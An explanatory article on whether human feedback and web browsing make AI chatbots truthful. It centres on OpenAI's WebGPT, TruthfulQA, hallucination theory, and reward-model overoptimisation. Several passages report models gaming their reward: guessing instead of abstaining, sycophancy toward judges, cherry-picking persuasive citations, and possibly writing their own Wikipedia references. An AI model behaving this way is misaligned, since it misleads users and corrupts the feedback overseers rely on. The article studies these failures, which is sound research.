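# Human feedback and web browsing as ways to make AI chatbots reliable

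## The claim that feedback and browsing make chatbots reliable

Developers use human feedback and web browsing to make AI chatbots state fewer falsehoods, and the big chatbots of 2026 combine the two. People give feedback by showing a system how to answer, judging its answers or writing down what a good answer needs. Developers then use this feedback to train the system or to choose among its answers. A system with web browsing looks things up while it answers and can point to the pages it used.

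In December 2021, about a year before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI announced WebGPT, a language model it had trained to search the web, read pages and cite them. OpenAI concluded that human feedback combined with tools like a web browser was "a promising path towards robustly truthful, general-purpose AI systems". It acknowledged that the system "struggles with challenging or unfamiliar circumstances" but still considered it significant progress.

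The two sentences are slightly in tension. A robustly truthful system stays truthful when the questions get hard or strange, and WebGPT did poorly on such questions. The conclusion was therefore a forecast that more work on human feedback and browsing would correct this weakness, which can now be checked against five years of evidence.

### How a language model learns, and why it states falsehoods

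A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. In a stage called pretraining, developers use a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts well how the writing continues. The model can then answer a question by repeatedly adding a likely next word to the text. Pretraining does not include any check on whether the writing is true.

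A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations have more than one cause, and the right fix depends largely on the cause.

Some false answers come from learning the training text too well. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used the term *imitative falsehood* for a false answer that is likely in the training text, such as a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, the OpenAI model on which WebGPT was based, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. A smaller version answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, which is an exaggeration but closer to the truth. This is probably because people often write down the superstition and the larger model had learned their writing better. The largest models in each family that Lin and colleagues tested were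 generally the least truthful.

Other hallucinations come from learning too little. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The model was making up dates, not repeating a popular myth. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned one cannot work it out. Kalai and colleagues show that such errors would arise even if every sentence in the training text were true. They estimate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays.

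Larger models trained on more text should make fewer errors caused by missing facts, such as a person's birthday. As Lin and colleagues point out, they should also repeat more popular misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. Browsing may well supply the missing birthday, but a search about broken mirrors can turn up more people who believe in the bad luck. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), the research paper behind OpenAI's announcement, reports a failure of this kind. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, WebGPT replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". The researchers chose this example to show the system at its worst. Overall, WebGPT produced fewer imitative falsehoods than GPT-3, which they attribute to the search engine's filtering and their instructions to prefer trustworthy sources.

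### The methods and their vocabulary

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers need a further stage, called post-training, to make it answer questions well, and they use most human feedback in this stage. The simplest form of feedback is the *demonstration*, a record of a person doing the task, which developers train the model to copy. For WebGPT, people answered questions using a simplified browser while software logged their searches, clicks and quotations. A model trained only on demonstrations is unlikely to perform much better than the people who gave them.

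A *comparison* is a person's judgement of which of two answers to the same question is better. People cannot compare every answer a model will produce, so developers use comparisons to train a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts which answer people would prefer and gives any new answer a score.

Developers can use the score in two ways. In *reinforcement learning*, the model answers many practice questions, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. In *best-of-n*, also called rejection sampling, the software draws n answers from the model, perhaps 64, and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This takes no extra training but more computing for each question. In both methods, the score is a proxy for people's judgement, which is itself a proxy for the truth. If developers optimise for the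 score too strongly, the answers can stop improving or get worse, which researchers call *overoptimisation*.

A *browsing tool* is software that lets a model search the web and read pages while it answers. If the answer cites pages, people can check its *citation support*, meaning whether the cited source says what the answer attributes to it. A supported answer can still be false if the source is wrong.

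OpenAI required citations largely to make the judges' task easier. Someone deciding whether a technical claim is true may have to research the subject from scratch, whereas checking the claim against a quoted passage takes much less work. Nakano and colleagues add that people agree with one another more often when the procedure is this clear. But training then favours whatever convinces the judges. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that a sufficiently capable model would choose persuasive sources even where they gave an unfair account of the evidence, and it reported early signs of this in WebGPT. It thought citations would eventually not be enough, and hoped that debate, in which models look for evidence both for and against a claim, would help.

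*Abstention* means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". It would have been the right response to the birthday question. But Kalai and colleagues observe that most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, so developers who tune their models to do well on such tests can expect those models to guess.

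*Distribution shift* is a difference between the questions a model was trained on and the questions people later ask it. WebGPT's training questions came mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Questions built around superstitions were different, and Nakano and colleagues suspect that this is why the system sometimes quoted very poor sources in reply. OpenAI's phrase about "unfamiliar circumstances" refers to the same problem.

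### Accurate, dependable, useful

The word "reliable" combines three different qualities. An answer is accurate if it is true. A chatbot is dependable if its answers stay true when people repeat the question, reword it or ask about an unusual case. It is useful if it helps the person who asked.

A chatbot can give an accurate answer without being dependable. In an invented example, a woman on a small island asks a chatbot when the last ferry leaves on Sunday. It correctly answers 18:40 and links to the ferry company's timetable. Her friends then ask the same question nine more times, and two of the replies give 17:10, which comes from the winter timetable. For a Sunday when no ferries run, the chatbot still answers 18:40.

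That answer was not much use to her either, because she has a car and the 18:40 sailing takes only foot passengers. An answer of 18:30 would have been false, but a foot passenger who trusted it would still have caught the boat. A chatbot that answered all such questions by telling people to ask at the harbour would never say anything false, but it would help hardly anyone. An answer can also be fully supported by its citation and still be wrong, as 18:40 would have been if the company had moved the sailing and forgotten to update the linked page.

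Researchers face the same problem when they score truthfulness. Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false, so a model that gave this reply to every question would get a perfect score. They therefore score separately whether an answer is informative. The most truthful version of GPT-3 in their main tests answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% both truthfully and informatively. Reporting only the 58% would make the model look much more helpful than it was. The person who took the same test scored 94% and 87%.

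Dependability is harder to judge from a score. A chatbot that is right nine times in ten may fail on the same tenth of questions every time, or it may fail occasionally on any question. Asking again can expose the occasional errors but not the consistent ones. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same person's birthday, so anyone who asked more than once could tell something was wrong. But a model can keep repeating, in the same words, that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

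OpenAI's phrase "robustly truthful" covers accuracy and dependability but not usefulness, which the judges who compared WebGPT's answers also considered. The distinction affects how to interpret the evidence, because a method can improve one of the three and reduce another. For example, training a model to abstain more often can make it more accurate but less useful.

### Where people enter the process

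People affect what a search-equipped chatbot tells its users at five points.

- They show the task. The model picks up its way of searching and writing from demonstrations, including any bad habits of the people who gave them.
- They judge answers. If judges favour answers that agree with them, the reward model will learn to favour such answers too, and the result is *sycophancy*: telling users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy.
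- They write criteria. These may be instructions to judges or a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, often by experts, for grading an answer. OpenAI had to settle what makes a source reliable and which claims are too obvious to need one, and called these difficult judgment calls.
- They write the web pages that the model reads, with whatever mistakes, jokes and sales talk the pages contain.
- They check answers in use, or fail to. Nakano and colleagues warned that citations make an answer look more authoritative, which could add to *automation bias*, people's tendency to lean too heavily on what a machine suggests.

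Developers have some control over the demonstrations, the judging and the criteria, but very little over the web or users' habits. The points are also less independent than they look. If a cited page contains an error, a judge who checks the answer against that page will miss it, and so will a user who follows the link. The way users phrase a question also affects the answer. WebGPT usually accepted a question's assumptions, so a user who began with a mistaken belief could come away still holding it, with a citation to support it.

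### Chatbots with search in late 2026

WebGPT was a research prototype, but its successors are among the most widely used products in the world. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September across all uses. European Union law also requires the company to publish a figure for search alone. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 30 September 2026, up from 159.1 million over the six months to March. Search Engine Journal compared the March figure with the legal threshold of 45 million for the strictest rules. On 31 August, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the search feature is now subject to duties that include risk assessments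 and independent audits.

Google reaches still more people because it puts AI answers into its ordinary search engine. Fortune (2026) reported in May that AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results, reached more than 2.5 billion users. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, had over a billion users a month. These are the companies' own counts, they overlap, and none of them measures how often people act on an answer without opening a source.

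Several kinds of evidence bear on the 2021 forecast, and each has limits. Mathematical theory can establish which errors feedback and search could correct in principle. Training experiments measure the effect of adding demonstrations, comparisons or rubrics, but the same sort of judge who supplied the training material usually evaluates the results. Tests of one model with and without web access isolate the effect of browsing, and tests with misleading or unanswerable questions directly examine the weakness that OpenAI admitted. Other studies measure how well judges spot errors and whether users who read the answers end up better informed. Audits of public chatbots come closest to what users encounter, but an auditor who finds a false answer often cannot tell whether the model, the search engine or the page was at fault.

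## Theory: what feedback and search can and cannot correct

### Why pretraining leaves errors behind

Kalai and colleagues derived their estimate about birthdays from a more general result. They proved that a model that is poor at telling valid statements from errors must also write errors, at a rate at least roughly twice its misclassification rate.

They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. In the recognition test, half the statements come from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the statement counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. The result is:

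error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the chance that a statement the model writes is false. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The term δ is the difference between the share of the model's writing above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model that always names a date has no reason to prefer any one, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so every date counts as an error, including the true one, and the model gets half the test wrong. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

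Pretraining keeps δ small. If a model put too much probability on the statements above the threshold, scaling all those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such improvements. A model could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", or by only repeating sentences from its training text, but it would then predict text poorly. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucination inevitable only for models with no training after pretraining.

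Facts seen once matter because they can be used to estimate how much has not been seen, a method Kalai and colleagues trace to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species that appear only once in the log, about a fifth of the next birds should be of species new to her. Similarly, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once indicates how often the model will face a fact it has never seen. The theorem subtracts correction terms, which for birthdays and a billion training examples come to about one percentage point if δ is zero. A 20% share of facts seen once then implies an error rate of at least 19%. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often in their training data.

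Browsing can fix many of these errors, but not all, because some birthdays are not on the web. It does little for errors that come from poor reasoning, such as when DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Post-training could remove many of the remaining errors by teaching the model to abstain, but right-or-wrong grading discourages this, because even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but perhaps less than it would give a passable answer containing a hallucination.

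To make abstaining worthwhile, Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, telling the model what it is, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores zero. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, which must be a slip.) A model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 for answering, so it should abstain. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same answer would have an expected score of +0.6. At 80% confidence, the expected score with the penalty is +0.2, so the model should answer.

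The argument applies equally to a model with a browser, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search turns up nothing useful. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*, that some questions will always be unanswerable, however good search becomes.

They also tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 short factual questions of a benchmark called SimpleQA. They tried a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading the remedy reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer chasing accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the remedy improved the score for every model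 at every penalty they tried. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

In the same experiment, all four models scored below zero without the remedy when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. They were overconfident even though they had been told the scoring rule. A penalty can only train a model to act on its confidence, which helps only if that confidence roughly matches how often the model is right. A model that is 95% confident in a popular misconception will still state it when the threshold for answering is 75%.

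### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the idea that incentives are the root of the problem. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, only continues patterns in text, with no internal mechanism for withholding an answer and no representation of what it does not know. In their view, its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is, and a model trained to say "I don't know" has merely learned one more pattern. They favour an outside check, called a Licensing Oracle, that compares each claim with a structured database and forces the system to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

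The oracle's results are good evidence for outside checks where a suitable database exists, but they are not evidence that training cannot help. Learned abstention is still useful if it happens at the right times. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' internal activity helped predict whether their answers were correct, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models have no usable sign of their own ignorance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports training experiments in which moderate rewards for "I don't know" considerably reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. Still, Ackermann and Emanuilov seem right that incentives alone will not eliminate errors. A browsing tool is a looser version of the outside check they want, though nobody has verified the web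 the way one might verify a database.

Other theorists dispute how far the errors depend on calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies that keeps δ small. *Innovation* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Wu and colleagues that hallucination is inevitable, in their framework, even without calibration. This is compatible with the point about abstaining, because a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, so any such proof must require the model to do more than abstain. The practical question is how much a model can answer before errors become unavoidable.

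*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them by experiment. Its own design compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve the fact in both cases, but what counts as an honest answer differs.

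In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing argues that users want confident answers and would dislike a chatbot that often declined to give one. Xing adds that estimating confidence properly takes more computing than guessing. Kalai and colleagues can reply that the threshold may vary with the stakes, since an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. But if people do prefer confident answers, that preference will also affect the human feedback that is supposed to correct the model.

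### What a reward model learns

To get from comparisons to scores, WebGPT's reward model, like most since, used a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the *sigmoid* of the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

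The reward model's formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Suppose 73% of judges prefer a confident false answer to a cautious true one. A perfectly trained reward model will then score the false answer one point higher, and collecting more comparisons from the same judges will only make the estimate of that gap more precise. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models favour confidence and fluency in this way, so training chatbots to score well on them pushes the chatbots towards detailed fabrication.

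Judges may often prefer the true answer, and then the same formula favours it. Feedback can make a chatbot repeat a popular misconception less often if the judges know it is false or can check. It cannot be expected to correct errors that the judges share or fail to notice.

When developers use reinforcement learning, they usually do not train for the score alone. They maximise:

average score − β × divergence from the starting model

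The Kullback–Leibler *divergence* measures how far the trained model has drifted from the starting model. It is the logarithm of how many times likelier an answer is under the trained model than under the starting model, averaged over the trained model's answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Nakano and colleagues included such a penalty when they trained WebGPT by reinforcement learning, to reduce overoptimisation. A reward model's scores become less trustworthy as answers become less like those it was trained on.

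### How optimisation outruns the reward model

Measuring overoptimisation directly would require people to judge an enormous number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models. They then optimised answers for a small model's score while tracking the gold model's score. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and eventually fell, while the small model's score kept climbing.

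The curves they fitted use d, the square root of the divergence:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and this β is different from the one that sets the penalty for drifting. Roughly, α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation worsens them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, a fairly demanding test.

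For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. If an answer scores higher than a fraction u of the starting model's answers, keeping the best of n makes it n × u^(n−1) times as likely, and averaging the logarithm of that factor gives ln n − (n − 1)/n. For the 64 answers that the largest WebGPT model drew, this is:

ln 64 − 63/64 = 4.16 − 0.98 ≈ 3.2 nats

So d is about 1.8. Going from 64 answers to 60,000 only raises the divergence to about 10 nats, because each further answer is less likely to beat the best so far. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. The best of 64 answers would reach 92% of that peak, so a developer with this reward model would have little reason to draw more than 64.

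Gao and colleagues offer several explanations for the fall. If a score is quality plus noise, choosing the answer with the highest score partly selects for noise. This makes the gains smaller than the scores suggest but does not by itself make answers worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps.

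Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The penalty for drifting worked much like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score available at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They recommend collecting fresh feedback as the model changes, which their formula implies should soften the decline.

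More feedback has diminishing returns, however. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show that in a simplified model the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. If comparisons are the limiting factor, going from 30,000 to 300,000 increases the best achievable gain by only about 11%. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which again used a large reward model in place of people. A developer who has few comparisons should therefore also keep the divergence small.

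*Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, describes a worse case in theory. If the reward model occasionally makes extremely large errors, some models can earn an arbitrarily high score without being any more useful than the starting model, despite the penalty for drifting from it. If very large errors are rare enough, the penalty prevents this. Which case applies to a given reward model has to be measured.

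Gao and colleagues noticed similar-looking curves with WebGPT, so the effect is probably not peculiar to their setup. But the gold model stands in for the judges, so the experiments measure only the gap between the reward model and the judges. Gao and colleagues acknowledge another gap, between what judges choose and what they really want. This second gap is more troubling for truthfulness, because a reward model that predicted the judges perfectly would still reproduce their mistakes. To reduce these mistakes, OpenAI gave the judges citations.

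### Whether judging support amounts to judging truth

OpenAI's case for citations, set out as an argument, has four premises:

1. People can tell whether a source supports a claim more easily than whether the claim is true.
2. The source is reliable.
3. The quotation gives a fair account of the source.
4. The system did not pick the evidence for its power to persuade.

If all four hold, people who judge support are in effect judging truth, and their feedback trains the model to be truthful.

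Support does seem easier to judge, at least when the claim is simple and the passage is explicit. WebGPT's judges did no research of their own. Nakano and colleagues asked them whether a reliable reference or common knowledge backed each claim. Accepting common knowledge is a weakness, because many people take popular misconceptions to be common knowledge. Support is also harder to judge when an answer combines several passages. If one page gives the side effects of one drug and another page gives those of a second, neither may support the claim that the first is safer. Nakano and colleagues found that judges had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations, and WebGPT's hallucinations were typically of this kind, made while paraphrasing or combining sources.

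Reading the passage more carefully does not settle whether its source is reliable. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) asks developers to state what they are checking answers against, such as the retrieved documents or the world itself. WebGPT's judges rated how trustworthy the sources were, but a judge who does not know the subject can rely on little besides the site's reputation. Reputation may work well as a guide in medicine, where there are well-known authorities, and badly in a local dispute.

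WebGPT's software let it quote only text that was on the page, so it could not invent a passage, but it could still take one out of context. For example, a page might read "Many gardeners swear by coffee grounds. Trials have found no benefit." Quoting only the first sentence would be accurate word for word but would misrepresent the page. A judge would have to open the page to notice, which brings back some of the work that citations were supposed to save.

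The most serious difficulty is the selection of evidence, because the strength of a supporting passage as evidence depends on how it was found. Suppose a randomly chosen page on the subject would support a true claim 70% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. Starting from even odds, one supporting page raises the probability that the claim is true to 88%. Now suppose the system searches until it finds support, and can find it for 99% of true claims and 80% of false ones. The same passage then raises the probability to only 55%. The judge sees identical text in both cases and cannot tell how it was found.

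Training a model on whatever convinces the judges makes cherry-picking worse over time, and OpenAI saw early signs of this in WebGPT. Cherry-picked citations can also lead to overoptimisation when a reward model chooses among many answers. If one in a hundred answers written with search is false but cites an unusually persuasive source, the chance that at least one such answer appears among 64 is 47%, and the reward model may well rank it first. Drawing many answers also has a real benefit, because the system visits more pages and can compare what it finds. Whether this benefit outweighs the harm depends on how often the most persuasive evidence is also the best. Debate and AI critics that look for flaws in an answer are attempts to make that happen more often.

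Citations therefore protect best against errors that come from missing facts. A birthday in an official biography, for example, is hard to misread or quote selectively. On contested subjects, citations protect much less.

### How small errors multiply

An answer based on search can go wrong at several steps, even without cherry-picking. In the earlier example of the invented ferry timetable, the system has to find pages about the ferry, choose the current timetable over last winter's, read the Sunday column correctly, and combine the time with a notice on another page about public holidays.

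A system can do very well at each separate step and still give many wrong answers. If each of the four steps succeeds 95% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, and a mistake at any step spoils the answer, the chance of a correct answer is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%. At 90% per step, it is 66%. A question that needs three facts takes ten steps, because the system must find, choose and read each fact correctly and then combine all three. At 95% per step, the chance of a correct answer is then only 60%.

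This calculation underestimates the success rate if the system can catch its own mistakes. For example, a model that detects an old date on the timetable can search again. If it catches and repairs half its errors at each of the four steps, the success rate rises from 81% to 90%. But the calculation overestimates the success rate on unfamiliar questions, where every step may become less reliable at once. A rare subject has fewer pages about it, those pages may be worse, and the model has less background knowledge for detecting mistakes. This may be part of why WebGPT did worse on such questions than its overall results suggested.

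Human feedback corrects some steps better than others. In WebGPT's reinforcement learning, the reward model scored the finished answer and its references at the end. A judge can catch a misread passage by comparing it with the answer, but cannot easily notice that a relevant page is missing. A low score also does not show which step failed, so the model has to learn this from many examples.

Guessing makes failed searches more harmful. Suppose two systems' searches each succeed 81% of the time. When a search fails, one system abstains and the other guesses, with a one in ten chance of being right. The guesser gets about 83% of all questions right and 17% wrong. The system that abstains gets 81% right and none wrong, but right-or-wrong grading ranks it lower. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, the system that abstains scores 0.81 per question and the guesser about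 0.32. To abstain at the right times, though, a system has to know that its search has failed, which is obvious when the results page is empty but not when the system has misread a timetable.

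## The first training experiments, 2021 and 2022

Between December 2021 and September 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind described three systems that combined human feedback with web search: WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow. Facebook's researchers had connected a language model to a search engine earlier in 2021. The models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3 and its contemporaries, so the scores from these experiments don't show how often a current chatbot is right. The experiments are still useful for working out what feedback and browsing each contribute, because the researchers published what they asked people to do and tested several stages of training separately.

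### WebGPT's text browser

GPT-3 could only read and write text, so Nakano and colleagues built it a text-based browser. At each step the software gave the model a written summary containing the question, the passages it had quoted so far, its past actions, part of the current page and the number of actions left. The model replied with a command to search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop browsing. The summary was its only memory, so when it left a page it lost anything it hadn't quoted.

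Nakano and colleagues give an example in which the question is how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. The first command searches for "how to train crows to bring you gifts", and the second opens a page called "Gifts From Crows" on a birdwatching site. The third quotes a sentence claiming that crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans, and the software stores the quotation with the page's title and domain name. The fourth returns to the search results, with 96 actions left.

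When the model stopped browsing or reached a limit, the software gave it the question and the stored quotations and prompted it to answer. For a question about why people decided that certain words were "bad", WebGPT had collected five passages from three websites. In one, from Vermont Public Radio, a cognitive scientist explains that such words tend to concern parts of life that people don't like discussing in public, "like bathroom functions". WebGPT wrote nearly the same sentence and cited the passage by number, but did not mention that this was one scientist's view. A judge could check the sentence in seconds. But the answer cited only two of the five passages, both from the radio station's page, so it had less support than its list of references suggested.

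Nakano and colleagues also removed Reddit and Quora from the search results so that the model could not copy answers from them. They did not let it fill in forms either. They point out that a model able to edit Wikipedia could write its own reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would probably encourage this if the model ever did it by chance.

### From demonstrations to the best of 64

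Fifty-six contractors, most of them with a university degree, provided the human feedback, and five of them provided about half of it. They recorded 6,209 demonstrations at about 15 minutes each (roughly 1,550 hours in total) and made 21,548 comparisons at about 10 minutes each (roughly 3,600 hours). More than 90% of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), the Reddit forum for simple explanations.

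In the full procedure for comparing two answers, contractors rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well they supported each claim, compared the answers on several points and then decided which was more useful overall. Their instructions ranked unsupported claims as the most important consideration, ahead of whether the answer dealt with the question. For most of the project, contractors could skip everything except the final verdict in nine out of ten comparisons. Training used only that verdict, so ten minutes of work contributed just "A is better", "B is better" or "equally good". Two contractors judging the same pair agreed 73% of the time.

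The researchers first trained GPT-3 to copy the demonstrations by predicting which command a person had given at each step. GPT-3 would not otherwise have known the commands. The researchers then made a reward model by removing the part of this trained model that chooses the next word and training the model to output a single score instead. They used about 16,000 comparisons for this and kept the other 5,500 for testing.

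Nakano and colleagues tried both ways of using the reward model's score. In reinforcement learning, the model researched and answered practice questions, and after each browsing session it wrote 15 more answers from the same quotations. They added the extra answers because the writing accounted for slightly more of the variation in scores than the browsing did, although browsing took many more steps. Judges' preferences apparently depended at least as much on how WebGPT used its sources as on which ones it found. In best-of-64, the copying model researched and answered each question 64 times, and the reward model picked one answer.

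Judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to the copying model's single answers 68% of the time. They preferred the answers from reinforcement learning 58% of the time, and combining the two methods gave little more than best-of-64 alone. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, so the reward model has less variety to choose from. OpenAI therefore left reinforcement learning out of its main tests, and WebGPT's headline results come from a model that copies people, plus a reward model that chooses among its answers.

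### What the comparisons added

Judges preferred WebGPT's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time. OpenAI credited the human feedback that followed the training on demonstrations, since a model that only copies people would not be expected to beat them. Nakano and colleagues also mention that a copying model might beat its teachers by averaging out their occasional mistakes.

The other results make that explanation unlikely. If preferences follow the reward model's formula, a 68% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.75 points and a 56% preference to a gap of 0.24. The copying model would then be about 0.51 points below the demonstrators, and judges would prefer its answers only about 37% of the time. This estimate combines two separate experiments, but it suggests that copying alone produced clearly worse answers than the demonstrators wrote and that choosing among 64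 answers made up the difference.

Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the score of the model trained to copy them by about 0.13 points, which meant it was preferred over the earlier version 53% of the time. If that trend had continued, closing a gap of 0.75 points would have taken more than fifty times as many demonstrations.

OpenAI described WebGPT's factual accuracy as similar to the demonstrators', so the judges must have preferred its answers mostly for other qualities. The judges also followed the same procedure as the people whose comparisons had trained the reward model, so they measured how well WebGPT had learned to satisfy that procedure. This is reasonable to measure, but it favours WebGPT somewhat.

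For the comparison with Reddit, Nakano and colleagues removed the citations from WebGPT's answers and hired new judges, who got only short instructions, which included checking doubtful claims with a search engine. These judges preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. That is higher than the 56% against the demonstrators, but many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort replies, and people go there for original explanations, which the judges were not told to value. Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with the demonstrators more meaningful.

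### Why the effects of browsing and feedback are hard to separate

To separate the effects of the browser and the comparisons, OpenAI would have needed four versions of the system, one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone. It reported no version that had learned from such comparisons without a browser. Even the 68% result mixes the two effects, because best-of-64 gives the system 64 browsing sessions instead of one. The reward model may be choosing the best-written answer or the answer from the search that happened to find the best material.

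Nakano and colleagues also ran a smaller test that comes closer to isolating the effect of browsing. They trained GPT-3 on 256 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of short trivia questions, and it then answered 58.7% of the test questions correctly. A second version, which could also read what the copying model had found and written, answered 69.5% correctly. On questions that did not overlap with the training questions or answers, the first version scored 39.0% and the second 52.4%. The gain involved no comparisons, but it did rely on demonstrations, which had taught the copying model how to search.

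Some evidence also suggests that feedback helps without browsing. Lin and colleagues later collected results in which InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human preferences but not connected to the web, beat the original GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. WebGPT did better still. Each method probably helps without the other, but these experiments don't show how much of WebGPT's improvement came from each.

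### WebGPT on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA was OpenAI's main test of unfamiliar questions. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wrote them so that some people would answer them wrongly. They tested their first batch on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. They count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so a statement that holds only within astrology counts as false.

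A model might fail such questions because of their odd phrasing and not because it has learned a misconception. To check, Lin and colleagues turned a set of questions into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words in each. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the altered questions but worse on the originals, so phrasing is probably not the main problem. The answer key also seems sound, since outside checkers disagreed with only about 6% to 7% of it.

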